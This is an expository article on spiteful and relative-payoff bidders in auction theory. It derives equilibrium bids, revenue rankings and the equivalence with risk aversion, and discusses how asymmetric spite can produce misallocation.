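# Spiteful bidders and relative-payoff objectives in auctions and markets

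## What a spiteful bidder is

An auction uses bids to decide who gets an item and what the buyer pays. Governments use auctions to sell radio spectrum and mining rights, search engines use them to sell advertising space, and Dutch growers use them to sell cut flowers. Economists who model auctions usually assume that a bidder cares only about her own profit. Under this assumption, a bidder who loses makes no profit or loss and does not care how much the winner paid.

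A spiteful bidder wants to win at a good price, like any other bidder, but if she loses, she would rather the winner paid a lot. "Spite" is the usual technical term for this preference, even when there is no malice behind it. A telephone company, for example, may worry that a competitor will buy spectrum cheaply and have money left over for a price war.

### Auctions among selfish bidders

In the simplest models, one item is for sale and each bidder has a private value for it, meaning that she knows what it is worth to her and would not revise that value if she learned what the others thought. A painting bought to hang at home comes close to this case. With an oil lease, by contrast, one company's geological survey would change every other company's estimate. The economist William Vickrey analysed the private-value case in 1961, assuming that values are drawn independently from the same distribution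 and that bidders are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff. *Improvements to Auction Theory and Inventions of New Auction Formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) reviews his results and later work.

In first-price and second-price auctions, bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins. She pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In an English auction, the price rises openly and bidders drop out until one is left, who wins at the price where the runner-up quit. Theorists often picture each English bidder holding down a button and releasing it, for good, when the price gets too high for her. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. This gives bidders the same choice as a first-price auction, so the Dutch format needs no separate treatment here. In all these auctions, the winner's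 material payoff is her value minus the price, and a loser's is zero.

In a first-price auction, a bidder's best bid depends on what the others will bid. If she bids her full value, she earns nothing by winning, and if she bids much less, she will often lose. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of bidding rules from which no bidder gains by departing alone. For example, two selfish bidders might each have a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If one bids half her value, the other bidder wins with probability 2b when she bids b (up to one half). If the other bidder's value is v, she expects to earn 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best response to a rival who does the same, which makes it an equilibrium.

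A selfish bidder's decision is much simpler in a second-price auction. Suppose the item is worth 5 to her, and call the highest rival bid h. If h is below 5, a bid of 5 wins and she pays h. A higher bid would win at the same price, and a bid below h would lose the item and the profit. If h is above 5, a bid of 5 loses and she pays nothing, while a bid high enough to win would make her pay more than the item is worth to her. Bidding her value is therefore a dominant strategy: it is at least as good as any other bid whatever h is, so she doesn't need to predict what her rivals will do. By the same reasoning, a selfish bidder in an English auction should stay in until the price reaches her value.

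Vickrey found that under his assumptions the first-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue on average. The first-price winner pays the highest bid instead of the second-highest, but first-price bidders bid below their values by just enough to cancel the difference. In the example above, the lower of the two values averages 1/3, which is the average second-price revenue. The higher value averages 2/3, and the first-price winner bids half of it, so average first-price revenue is also 1/3. Economists call this revenue equivalence. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Roger Myerson extended it in 1981 to every auction that gives the item to the bidder who values it most, provided the bidders are risk-neutral and alike before they learn their values, and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing.

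Both results depend on bidders being selfish. In the argument for truthful bidding, a bidder who loses gets a payoff of zero, but in a second-price auction her bid may still set the price the winner pays. A selfish bidder ignores this effect because it doesn't change her own payoff.

### The spite weight

Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, change the standard model in one place, the utility of a bidder who loses. A bidder with value v gets

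- v − p if she wins and pays p;
- −α × (w − p) if she loses to a rival who values the item at w and pays p.

The spite weight α measures how much she dislikes one unit of a rival's material payoff, in units of her own. With α = 0.25, a rival's gain of 4 dollars bothers her as much as losing 1 dollar herself, and with α = 0 she is the selfish bidder of the standard theory. If the rival wins at a price above what the item is worth to him, his payoff w − p is negative and she is pleased.

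Sharma and Sandholm (2010) use an example in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* to show why truthful bidding is no longer dominant for a spiteful bidder. In a second-price auction with α = 0.1, bidder A values the item at 5 and bidder B values it at 10. If both bid their values, B wins, pays 5 and gains 5, which gives A a utility of −0.5. If A bids 8 instead, B still wins but pays 8 and gains only 2, so A's utility rises to −0.2. A pays nothing in either case because B outbids her.

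But she could not have been sure of that. Suppose B had valued the item at 6 and bid 6. A's bid of 8 would then have won, and she would have paid 6 for an item worth 5 to her, which gives her a utility of −1. If she had bid her true value, she would have lost to a rival who gained 1, and her utility would have been −0.1. A spiteful bidder who cannot see her rival's value has to weigh the gain from raising his price against the risk of winning at a loss, and the right bid depends on α and on how she expects him to bid.

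The spite term affects how she bids without changing the payment rules, so a loser still pays and receives nothing. But staying out of the auction is no longer neutral for her. Chen and Micali (2016) point out in *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful-Utility Model* that if a spiteful bidder opts out and a rival gets the item for free, her spite alone makes her utility negative.

### Selfishness, relative payoff and malice on one scale

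Several papers in computer science write the same preference in a different way. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, have bidders maximize a weighted difference between their own profit and their competitors'. Vetsikas and Jennings (2007), in *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*, spell it out as

(1 − a) × own profit − a × the sum of rivals' profits,

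where a runs from 0 to 1. Dividing the whole expression by (1 − a) changes none of the bidder's choices, and it leaves her own profit with a weight of 1 and her rivals' profits with a weight of a/(1 − a). So α = a/(1 − a). The conversion is worth doing with care, because Vetsikas and Jennings print their a as α, and a coefficient of 0.4 on their scale is a spite weight of about 0.67 on the one used here.

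With N bidders, the main landmarks are these:

| a | α | What the bidder maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | her own payoff (selfishness) |
| 1/N | 1/(N − 1) | her own payoff minus the average rival's |
| 1/2 | 1 | her own payoff minus the sum of her rivals' |
| 1 | infinite | her rivals' losses alone (pure malice) |

When there are only two bidders, the middle rows coincide at α = 1, and each bidder maximizes the difference between their own payoff and the other's. This is the relative-payoff objective. It makes the contest zero-sum, because whatever one bidder gains on that measure the other loses, so no agreement can benefit both. An ordinary auction creates value by moving an item to somebody who can use it, and two selfish bidders would both be better off if they could agree to bid low.

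Some models cap α at 1. Chen and Micali do so because they think a bidder should prefer gaining a dollar to making a competitor lose one, though they allow that extreme settings might justify a higher α. No finite α describes a purely malicious bidder, because she does not care what she pays.

### A weight for each rival, and spite that costs nothing

A single α puts the same weight on every rival. But a regional airline bidding for airport slots may fear one competitor and hardly notice the rest, so Sharma and Sandholm give a bidder a separate weight for each rival, which they call directed spite. Chen and Kempe (2012), in *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes*, arrange such weights in a matrix and let them be positive or negative, so a bidder can value one rival's gains while being spiteful toward another, and two bidders can put different weights on each other.

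Lexicographic spite is a much weaker motive. The bidder puts her own payoff first and harms rivals only when doing so doesn't lower it. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) defines her as a bidder who changes her bid if the new bid raises her own payoff, or if it leaves her payoff the same, makes at least one rival worse off and makes none better off. No positive α describes her, however small, because a bidder with α = 0.001 will still accept a tiny expected loss to inflict a large one.

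Even this faint motive can make bidders overbid in a second-price auction if they know their rivals' bids. If A knows that B is bidding 10, she can raise her own bid from 5 to just under 10 and remove almost all of B's profit without paying anything. Aradhye and colleagues test whether truthful bidding holds up for every possible combination of values, as if the bidders could see them all, and the second-price auction fails this test. When A is truly uncertain about B's bid, the temptation disappears, because any chance of winning at a loss outweighs the pleasure of hurting him. Lexicographic spite therefore matters most where the rules let a bidder know that an extra bid cannot win. Janssen and Kasberger (2019), in *On the Clock of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, study it in a format that governments have often used to sell spectrum, with rounds of rising prices followed by one last round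 of supplementary bids. Bidders in their model prefer, as a tie-breaker, to make rivals pay more.

### Where the weight comes from

The most obvious source of spite is dislike or envy. Morgan and colleagues quote a nineteenth-century art expert, Edmond Bonnaffé, who thought collectors' passion included a wish to stop other people owning anything. They also point to laboratory games outside auctions, such as the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject unequal offers, giving up their own share and depriving the proposer of the rest. Spite could explain this behaviour, but so could a dislike of inequality itself. Someone who dislikes inequality need not resent a rival who is doing worse than she is.

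A bidder with no feelings about her rivals can have the same preference for commercial reasons. Chen and Micali give the example of two oil companies that will keep competing after the sale of a large field. If one gets the field for almost nothing, it has both the oil and its cash to use against the other. If it pays a high price, the loser is at much less of a disadvantage. On this account, α is roughly the future profit a bidder loses for each dollar her rival gains today. "Spite" is a slightly unfair name for this preference, since the bidder is pursuing her own long-term interest. The commercial argument assumes that the rival's cash will matter later. A rival who can borrow freely will compete just as hard no matter how much she paid.

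Rewards for rank are a third source of spite. Vetsikas and Jennings have in mind contests such as the Trading Agent Competition, a tournament for bidding software, where entrants bid high for scarce goods partly to keep ahead of the others. The organizers create α when they decide how to score the entrants. The spiteful utility only approximates this incentive, because a prize for finishing first is the same whether the winner leads by a cent or a thousand dollars, while the spiteful utility changes with the size of the lead.

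The bidding equations don't depend on why a bidder is spiteful. Two bidders with the same value, the same α and the same beliefs will bid alike, even if one is envious and the other is protecting her market share. The reason does matter for judging the result and for choosing a remedy. An envious loser loses no money, while the oil company eventually will. Hiding the bidders' names might calm a personal feud, but it would do little in a market with two operators who both know who else is bidding. When the spite comes from a tournament's prize, the organizer can change the prize.

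### Fixed losses and shares in a rival

A bidder may also suffer when a particular rival wins. Philippe Jehiel and co-authors designed auctions for this case in the 1990s. Chen and Kempe distinguish it from spite because the loser's harm depends on who wins, not on what the winner pays.

The two motives lead to different bids. Suppose A and B are bidding in a second-price auction, and A values the item at 5 but loses 2 if B gets it. Winning at price p gives her 5 − p and losing gives her −2, so she wants to win at any price below 7. Bidding 7 is therefore a dominant strategy, and if she expects to lose, she gains nothing by raising the price B pays. A bidder with a positive α does gain from raising it, and her best bid depends on how she expects B to bid. The fixed loss is the better model for an oil company if its loss comes entirely from the rival owning the field and the price paid doesn't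 affect their later competition.

A firm that owns shares in a rival gains when the rival buys cheaply, as though α were negative. Morgan and colleagues compare their model with David Ettinger's 2002 analysis of two firms that each hold a stake in the other. In the first-price auction, the equilibrium bids have the same form with the sign changed. In the second-price auction, the starting point of the calculation also differs, because it has to be a bidder whose best bid is her own value. With cross-shareholdings, this is the bidder with the lowest possible value, who doesn't want to drive up a price that she partly pays. With spite, it is the bidder with the highest possible value, because nobody can outbid her and leave her to set the price.

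### How the model began

Sharma and Sandholm trace the game-theoretic study of spiteful bidding to a 2001 paper by Felix Brandt and Gerhard Weiß on "antisocial" agents in second-price auctions. The bidders in that paper give equal weight to their own profit and their rival's loss (α = 1), and Chen and Kempe describe its equilibria as those of two players who know each other's values. Morgan and colleagues started from laboratory experiments in which people kept bidding more than the selfish theory predicted. They hid each bidder's value from her rivals, let α vary, and found the equilibria of the first-price, second-price, English and Dutch auctions. Brandt and colleagues did the same for the two sealed-bid formats, using the weighted-difference utility. Both groups gave every bidder the same spite weight and found that revenue equivalence fails when bidders put any weight on a rival's profit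 while still caring about their own.

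## How equally spiteful bidders bid

Morgan and colleagues introduce spiteful bidding with an example that can be worked out by hand. Two bidders compete in a second-price auction, each with a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One bids his value. The other has α = 1, so she maximizes her own payoff minus his.

Call her value v, her bid b and his value w. If w is below b, she wins and pays w. If w is above b, he wins, pays b and gains w − b, which she counts as a loss of the same size. Averaged over every possible w, her utility is

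bv − b²/2 − (1 − b)²/2

The first two terms are her own expected payoff, and the last term is his expected payoff. The expression is largest at b = (v + 1)/2, halfway between her value and the highest possible value. If the item is worth 0.4 to her, she bids 0.7.

Raising her bid b slightly has two effects. It lets her beat a rival whose value is about b, and she then pays about b for something worth v to her. The rival also pays slightly more whenever he still outbids her, which happens with probability 1 − b. At b = v the first effect loses her nothing and the second benefits her, so she always bids at least a little above her value. She stops where the two effects balance, at b − v = 1 − b. For other spite weights α, the condition is b − v = α(1 − b), so with α = 0.1 the same bidder would bid only about 0.45.

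If both bidders had been truthful, each would have earned 1/6 on average. Her spiteful bid lowers her average payoff by 1/24, to 1/8, and his by 1/8, to 1/24. His average loss is three times hers, whatever her value is. The seller's average revenue rises from 1/3 to 11/24, which is 1/24 less than the bidders lose together. In a quarter of auctions, she wins an item that he values more and pays more than it is worth to her.

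A spiteful bidder can easily exploit a rival who bids truthfully, but the rival will not bid truthfully if he is spiteful too. When both bidders have the same α, each must choose a bid knowing that the other is making the same calculation.

### The first-price auction

Let F(v) be the probability that a rival's value is below v, and let f(v) be the density of values around v. (With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1.) Suppose everybody follows the same bidding rule b, under which higher values lead to higher bids. To test whether this rule is an equilibrium, imagine a bidder with value v who considers bidding as if her value were x. If she has one rival, she wins whenever his value is below x, and her expected utility is

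U(x) = (v − b(x)) F(x) − α ∫ₓ¹ (w − b(w)) f(w) dw

The first term is her profit when she wins and the second is the spite she feels when he does. The rule is an equilibrium only if she does best by choosing x = v, which requires the slope of U to be zero there. Differentiating and setting x = v gives

b′(v) F(v) = (1 + α) (v − b(v)) f(v)

The left side is the cost of raising her bid, since she pays more every time she wins. The right side is the gain from winning slightly more often. The rival she newly beats has the same value as she does and would have earned the same profit, v − b(v). A selfish bidder counts only the profit she gains, but a spiteful bidder also counts α times the profit her rival loses.

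Multiplying both sides by F(v)^α and collecting the terms in b turns the left side into the derivative of F(v)^(1+α) × b(v). Integrating then gives the bid:

b(v) = v − [∫₀ᵛ F(t)^(1+α) dt] / F(v)^(1+α)

A zero slope could mark a minimum. Morgan and colleagues rule this out by substituting the solution into the slope of U, which gives (v − x) f(x). This is positive when x is below v and negative when x is above v, so no other bid in the range does better.

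With n bidders, the exponent 1 + α becomes (n − 1)(1 + α). For evenly spread values the rule is

b(v) = v × (1 − 1/(n + α(n − 1)))

Two selfish bidders each bid half their value, while two bidders with α = 1 each bid two thirds of it, as three selfish bidders would. In general, a bidder with α = 1 bids like a selfish bidder facing twice as many rivals, because α enters the formula only through a factor that multiplies the number of rivals.

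In a first-price auction, overbidding means bidding more than a selfish bidder would, but never more than the bidder's own value. Brandt and colleagues describe first-price bidders as becoming "more truthful" as they become more spiteful, because their bids move up toward their values. With two bidders and α = 1, the extra amount is v/6. It grows with v because spite raises a first-price bid only through the wish to stop a rival from profiting. A bidder's close competitors have similar values, so they would make very little from winning if those values are low and much more if they are high.

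### The second-price auction

The second-price objective looks almost the same, but the bids in the two terms change places. She pays his bid when she wins, and he pays hers when she loses:

U(x) = ∫₀ˣ (v − b(w)) f(w) dw − α ∫ₓ¹ (w − b(x)) f(w) dw

Setting the slope to zero at x = v gives

α b′(v) (1 − F(v)) = (1 + α) (b(v) − v) f(v)

The left side is the bidder's satisfaction from making a rival pay more when he still wins. The right side is her loss from accidentally outbidding a rival with the same value. He would have won at b(v), which is more than v, and lost money. By outbidding him, she takes on that loss and also misses the satisfaction of seeing him bear it, so the factor is 1 + α.

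For any distribution of values, the solution is

b(v) = v + [∫ᵥ¹ (1 − F(t))^((1+α)/α) dt] / (1 − F(v))^((1+α)/α)

Evenly spread values allow a shortcut. Suppose each bid lies a fixed fraction c of the way from the bidder's value up to 1, so that b(v) = v + c(1 − v). The condition above becomes α(1 − c) = (1 + α)c, which gives c = α/(1 + 2α). Written out in full, the bid is

b(v) = ((1 + α)v + α) / (1 + 2α)

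With α = 1, the fraction is one third, so a bidder with a value of 0.4 bids 0.6. She would have bid 0.7 against a truthful rival. She bids less against a spiteful one partly because, if she only just beats him, he would have overpaid had he won, and she would have preferred that.

Bidders overbid by c(1 − v), which shrinks as v rises because a bidder's bid sets the price only when somebody else has a higher value. For a bidder with a value of 0 this is practically certain, and with α = 1 she bids 1/3. A bidder with the highest possible value can't push up anybody's price, so she bids truthfully. In first-price auctions, overbidding rises with value, which gives experimenters a specific difference to test for.

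The bidding rule for second-price auctions does not depend on the number of bidders, which Brandt and colleagues call surprising. With ten bidders, a bidder sets the price only if exactly one rival has a higher value and the other eight have lower ones. If she raises her bid slightly, she wins by accident only if one rival's value is level with hers and the other eight have lower values. Adding rivals changes the probability of both events by the same proportion, so the balance between them does not change.

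These formulas assume that a spiteful bidder subtracts a constant multiple of her rival's payoff from her own. Morgan and colleagues also give a more general argument that spite raises bids. In the selfish equilibrium with two bidders, a small change in a bidder's bid has no first-order effect on her own expected payoff, but a slightly higher bid lowers her rival's expected payoff in all the standard formats. So if her utility falls smoothly as her rival's payoff rises, whatever the exact shape, a small amount of spite raises her bid. Bidders still overbid in a version of the model where a loser cares about one arbitrary rival instead of the winner.

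### The English auction

English and second-price auctions are equivalent for selfish bidders with private values. They differ when there are three or more spiteful bidders, because bidders in an English auction can see how many others remain.

Suppose three bidders with α = 1 have values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. While all three are active, nobody can set the final price by dropping out, because the other two will keep bidding. This removes the usual reason for overbidding, so in the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues construct, the bidder with the lowest value drops out at her true value of 0.3.

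Two bidders now remain, and the next exit ends the auction. Each has learned that the other's value is above 0.3, but this doesn't change the second-price bid, which depends only on the relative likelihoods of values above the bidder's own. Ruling out low values doesn't affect these. Each therefore stays in until the price reaches what she would have bid in a sealed second-price auction. The bidder with a value of 0.5 quits at 2/3, which is the price the winner pays.

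A spiteful bidder with a low value does more damage by leaving early and letting somebody with a higher value drive up the price. The first bidder could outlast the second, who would leave at 0.5 if three people were still active. But she would then be alone against the bidder with a value of 0.8, and her best exit would be at about 0.53, so the winner would pay that instead of 0.67.

The English auction ends at the same price as the sealed second-price auction, so the two formats raise the same revenue. With ten spiteful bidders, nearly all bid above their values in the sealed auction, while in the English auction eight leave at exactly their values and only the last two go higher.

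Morgan and colleagues note that this is one of a continuum of equilibria. Bidders can leave the early stage according to almost any rule that rises with their values, as long as nobody stays beyond the price at which she would quit as one of the last two. The two highest-value bidders still meet at the end, and the price is unchanged. Because the early exit rule can vary, early exits above or below value are not evidence against spite.

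### Revenue, and what the bidders lose

The table shows the results for two bidders with evenly spread values. Pure malice is the limit as α grows without bound.

| α | First-price bid | Second-price bid | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Each bidder's payoff, first-price | Each bidder's payoff, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v/2 | v | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
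| 0.25 | 5v/9 | (5v + 1)/6 | 0.370 | 0.444 | 0.148 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 2v/3 | (2v + 1)/3 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| pure malice | v | (v + 1)/2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1 the seller gets 4/9 in the first-price auction and 5/9 in the second-price auction, compared with 1/3 when bidders are selfish. The whole increase comes from the bidders' profits. Because the bidders are equally spiteful and follow the same rule, the one with the higher value still wins, so the total divided between the seller and the bidders stays at 2/3.

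The second-price auction raises more revenue because a losing bidder can make the winner pay more without paying anything herself. In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid, so spite affects a losing bidder only by making her more eager to win.

Morgan and colleagues prove this ranking for any number of bidders and any smooth distribution of values when α is at most 1, adapting a proof by Jacob Goeree and John Turner for a different model. Brandt and colleagues find the same ranking even for slightly spiteful bidders. In *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, Tang and Sandholm (2012) derive a version of the revenue equivalence theorem for spiteful bidders and use it to give a shorter proof of the ranking for two bidders with evenly spread values. Sharma and Sandholm show that when bidders differ in spite, the item can go to someone other than the bidder who values it most, and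 the ranking can reverse.

How much the format matters depends on the number of bidders. For evenly spread values, the second-price auction's advantage is

α / [(n + α(n − 1)) (1 + 2α)]

With α = 1 and two bidders, the second-price auction's revenue advantage is 1/9, a quarter of first-price revenue. With ten bidders it is under 0.02 on revenue of almost 0.9, because competition has brought the price close to the winner's value. Morgan and colleagues describe the advantage as shrinking steadily as α grows, but their formula for two bidders gives an advantage that rises from zero to its maximum at α = 1 and then declines.

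Equally spiteful bidders give up money and gain nothing in return, even by their own standards. When two bidders both have α = 1, the difference between their payoffs is zero on average, as it would be if both were selfish. Each earns an average of 1/18 in the spiteful second-price auction, compared with 1/6 in a selfish one. Only a small part of each bidder's loss comes from her own spite. If one bidder bid truthfully while the other stayed spiteful, her average payoff would rise only from 1/18 to 2/27. Her rival's would rise to 4/27, so she would earn more money but fall behind, which a bidder with a relative-payoff objective wants to avoid.

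Under the same objective, the two bidders have the same expected utility in the first-price and second-price auctions, whatever their values, even though the second-price auction leaves them with half as much money.

Some second-price winners lose money. Suppose the runner-up's value is y. Since values are evenly spread, the winner's value is equally likely to be anywhere between y and 1. The price is the runner-up's bid, which lies a fraction c of the way from y to 1, so the winner's value is below the price with probability c, however many bidders there are. The winner pays more than her value in a third of auctions at α = 1 and in a sixth at α = 0.25. Winners never pay more than their value in the equilibrium of the first-price auction.

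The revenues are equal again under pure malice because neither format leaves the bidders any profit on average. A malicious bidder doesn't care what she pays, so she would rather bid high enough to win for certain, leaving her rival with nothing, than accept an outcome in which he expects a gain. In the first-price auction, each bidder therefore bids her full value, and the winner earns nothing. In the second-price auction, each bidder bids the average value of the rivals who could beat her. The winner may gain or lose, with equal probability when values are evenly spread, but her gains and losses cancel on average. In both formats, the seller therefore collects the highest bidder's full value on average.

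### When bidders know each other's values

Brandt and colleagues also find that when the bidders' values are public, revenue falls in the second-price auction and rises in the first-price auction.

Two bidders with α = 1 again make the reason easy to see. Nishimura, Saijo and colleagues (2005), in *SPITE and COUNTER SPITE in AUCTIONS*, work out the price at which a spiteful bidder is indifferent between winning and losing when she knows her rival's value. Winning at price p gives her v − p and losing at the same price gives her −α(w − p), so she is indifferent at

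p = (v + αw) / (1 + α)

With α = 1, both bidders have the same indifference price, halfway between their two values. If the values are 700 and 800, each would rather win at any price below 750 and lose at any price above it, so the price settles at 750 in both auctions. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the midpoint averages 1/2. When values are hidden, revenue is 4/9 in the first-price auction and 5/9 in the second-price auction, so the midpoint's average lies between the two.

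In the first-price auction, a bidder who can't see her rival's value shades her bid in the hope that his value is low. If she can see it, she has to bid up to the price at which he would give up. In the second-price auction with hidden values, the runner-up can bid too high against a winner who values the item only slightly more than she does, as in the cases described above. When values are public, she knows where to stop, and the winner no longer pays more than the item is worth to him.

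The high-value bidder in this example bids 750 for something worth 800 to her. Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2007), in *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions*, call this counter-spite. If she bid 800, her rival could safely bid up to 799. A lower bid limits how high he can bid without winning the item at a price he would regret.

Their earlier work also includes a version in which spite is reciprocal, so that a bidder's hostility depends on how hostile she believes her rival is. When values are hidden, bidders with a fixed α always overbid in a second-price auction, but in the reciprocal model truthful bidding is again a dominant strategy. When values are public, reciprocal bidders also overbid out of spite. The general argument that spite raises bids therefore applies to bidders who always want their rival to earn less, but not to those who become hostile only when provoked.

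### When losers care only about the price

The results hold up less well when the loser cares about something different. In *Auctions with Financial Externalities* (Maasland and Onderstal, 2003), a loser gets φ × p, where p is the price the winner pays and φ is a positive weight. She wants the winner to pay more but doesn't care how much he values the item. This describes heirs who auction the family estate among themselves and share the proceeds among the losers. It may also describe a telephone company that hopes the high price of a licence will force a rival to cut investment.

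A spiteful loser's utility, −α(w − p), can be written as αp − αw, and Maasland and Onderstal in effect keep the first term and drop the second. In the first-price auction, bids then fall as φ rises, whereas spite raises them. With two bidders and uniformly distributed values, each bids v/(2 + φ). At φ = 1 this is a third of her value, compared with half for a selfish bidder and two thirds for a spiteful one with α = 1.

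When two bidders have the same value v, a bidder who enjoys her rival's payment but doesn't mind his having the item gets v − p from winning at price p and φp from losing, so she prefers to lose once the price exceeds v/(1 + φ). The loser of a first-price auction can't affect the price, so she can only get φp by letting her rival win. A spiteful bidder also enjoys the rival's payment, but her dislike of his having the item offsets this, and she prefers winning at any price up to v. First-price overbidding therefore comes entirely from the part of spite that concerns the rival's benefit from the item, −αw, while the wish to see him pay lowers bids.

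In Maasland and Onderstal's model of the second-price auction, a bidder is less keen to win, but she can also raise the price if she loses. At φ = 1 and with evenly spread values, the bid is (2v + 1)/6, so bidders with values below 1/4 bid more than their values and the rest bid less. With two bidders, average revenue rises from 0.333 at φ = 0 to about 0.357 near φ = 0.18, then falls, returning to 0.333 at φ = 1/2 and dropping further after that. *Auctions with financial externalities* (2007), the published version, shows that a seller can't use the early rise to keep more money by promising losers a share of the proceeds.

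As in the spite results, the second-price auction still raises more than the first-price auction when there are two bidders and φ is between 0 and 1. But a company that wants to weaken its rivals won't necessarily bid aggressively. If its only concern is how much cash the rival has left, a first-price auction makes it bid less.

A reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, can lead bidders with different values to bid the same amount. Suppose that two bidders in Maasland and Onderstal's first-price auction have φ = 0.25, and the reserve is 0.4. A bidder with a value of 0.5 gains 0.1 whether she or her rival wins at the reserve. A bidder with a slightly lower value would like to win if nobody else bids and to lose if somebody does. Her best way to get both is to bid exactly the reserve, and everyone with a value between about 0.41 and 0.5 does so. Competition authorities sometimes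 treat identical bids as a sign of collusion, but Maasland and Onderstal point out that here they appear without any agreement.

### Spite and risk aversion

Before anyone proposed spite, economists explained high bids in first-price auctions by risk aversion. A risk-averse bidder prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. By raising her bid, she accepts a smaller profit if she wins in exchange for a better chance of winning. In a common model, a profit of t gives her a utility of t^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A bidder with ρ = 1 is risk-neutral, and lower values mean greater risk aversion. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because her attitude to a gamble stays the same when all its payoffs are multiplied by the same amount.

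Morgan and colleagues show that in a first-price auction this bidder and a spiteful one follow identical bidding rules. Suppose that the risk-averse bidder is selfish, has value v and considers bidding as if her value were x. She wins if all n − 1 rivals have lower values, so her expected utility is

(v − b(x))^ρ × F(x)^(n−1)

Taking logarithms makes this easier to differentiate and doesn't move the maximum. Setting the slope to zero at x = v gives

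ρ b′(v) / (v − b(v)) = (n − 1) f(v) / F(v)

which can be rearranged as

b′(v) F(v) = ((n − 1)/ρ) (v − b(v)) f(v)

The corresponding condition for n spiteful, risk-neutral bidders is

b′(v) F(v) = (n − 1)(1 + α) (v − b(v)) f(v)

The two equations, and therefore their solutions, are the same if 1/ρ = 1 + α. A spite weight of α = 1 corresponds to ρ = 1/2, or square-root utility. The match holds for every number of bidders and every distribution of values, so an experimenter can't tell the two models apart by changing either.

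Spiteful and risk-averse bidders also make similar trade-offs. Both pay more when they win in exchange for winning more often, and both value the extra chance of winning more than a selfish, risk-neutral bidder would. The spiteful bidder does so because winning denies her rival a profit, while the risk-averse bidder wants to reduce the risk of ending up with nothing.

Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, whose two-bidder experiments Morgan and colleagues cite, found that people bid about 0.667 of their values and estimated ρ at 0.47. The same bids fit α = 1 just as well. Inferring a bidder's value from a bid requires knowing how strong the motive is, but not which motive it is. A bid of 0.4 implies a value of 0.8 if the two bidders are selfish and risk-neutral, but only 0.6 if α = 1 or ρ = 1/2.

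Spite and risk aversion are equivalent only in the first-price auction and the strategically identical Dutch auction. In a second-price auction, truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy for a selfish bidder, however risk-averse she is. Risk aversion therefore raises the seller's revenue in the first-price auction and leaves it unchanged in the second-price auction, so the first-price auction earns more, which is the opposite of the ranking under spite.

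## When bidders differ in spite: wrong winners and escalation

When bidders are equally spiteful, they pay the seller more, but the bidder who values the item most still wins. When one bidder is more spiteful than another, they bid differently even if they value the item equally. The more spiteful bidder can then win an item that her rival values more, and the difference in value is lost.

### Expressed spite

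Sharma and Sandholm study two bidders, A and B, whose spite weights α_A and α_B may differ and whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They look for a first-price equilibrium in which each bidder bids a fixed fraction of her value, as equally spiteful bidders do.

The derivation is shortest in terms of margins. Let m_A be the profit A makes if she wins, divided by her bid. (A selfish bidder who bids half her value has a margin of 1.) If A raises her bid b slightly, she pays more whenever she wins, and because her chance of winning is proportional to b, so is this cost. In return she sometimes beats a rival who bid about the same. She then gains her own profit, m_A × b, and is spared the annoyance of his, which is worth α_A × m_B × b to her. Setting the cost equal to the gain and dividing by b gives the first equation below, and B's calculation gives the second:

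m_A + α_A m_B = 1

m_B + α_B m_A = 1

The solution for A is

m_A = (1 − α_A) / (1 − α_A α_B)

Two bidders with the same spite weight α each have a margin of 1/(1 + α). Sharma and Sandholm therefore ask which common spite weight would have produced A's bid, and call the answer her expressed spite:

expressed spite of A = 1/m_A − 1 = α_A (1 − α_B) / (1 − α_A)

They find that the same formula holds for the second-price auction and for the English auction with two bidders, a result they call surprising. In the second-price auction, let k_A be the amount by which A overbids, divided by the distance from her bid to 1. Balancing gains and losses then gives k_A + α_A k_B = α_A, with a matching equation for B. Replacing each k with 1 − m turns these into the first-price equations, so the expressed spite must be the same in both auctions.

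The table gives A's expressed spite for some of the combinations they calculate.

| A's true spite | B's spite is 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

When the two spite weights are equal, each bidder's expressed spite equals her true spite. Otherwise, the more spiteful bidder bids as if she were more spiteful than she is, and the less spiteful one bids as if she were less so. With α_A = 0.5, A bids as if her weight were 1 when B is selfish, but only 0.1 when α_B = 0.9. A very spiteful B bids close to his value, so he would profit little from winning and A has little reason to stop him. A would profit more from winning because she bids further below her value, which gives B more reason to bid high.

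### The wrong winner

In Sharma and Sandholm's example of a misallocation, A values the item at 0.9 and has α = 0.1, while B values it at 0.7 and has α = 0.7. Their expressed spites are 0.03 and 2.1. In a first-price auction A bids 0.46 and B bids 0.53, so B wins and the auction wastes 0.2 of value.

But these bids cannot be an equilibrium. Under the same formula, A never bids more than 0.51, even when her value is 1. B could cut his bid from 0.53 to just above 0.51, still win for certain, and pay less. Hubbard and Kirkegaard (2015), in *Asymmetric Auctions with More Than Two Bidders*, use this argument to show that two bidders in a first-price auction must share the same highest bid. Their bidders are selfish, but the argument also holds for spiteful ones, because a bidder who is certain to win already holds her rival's profit to zero. Sharma and Sandholm's equations do not rule out these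 bids because they allow the probability of winning to rise above 1.

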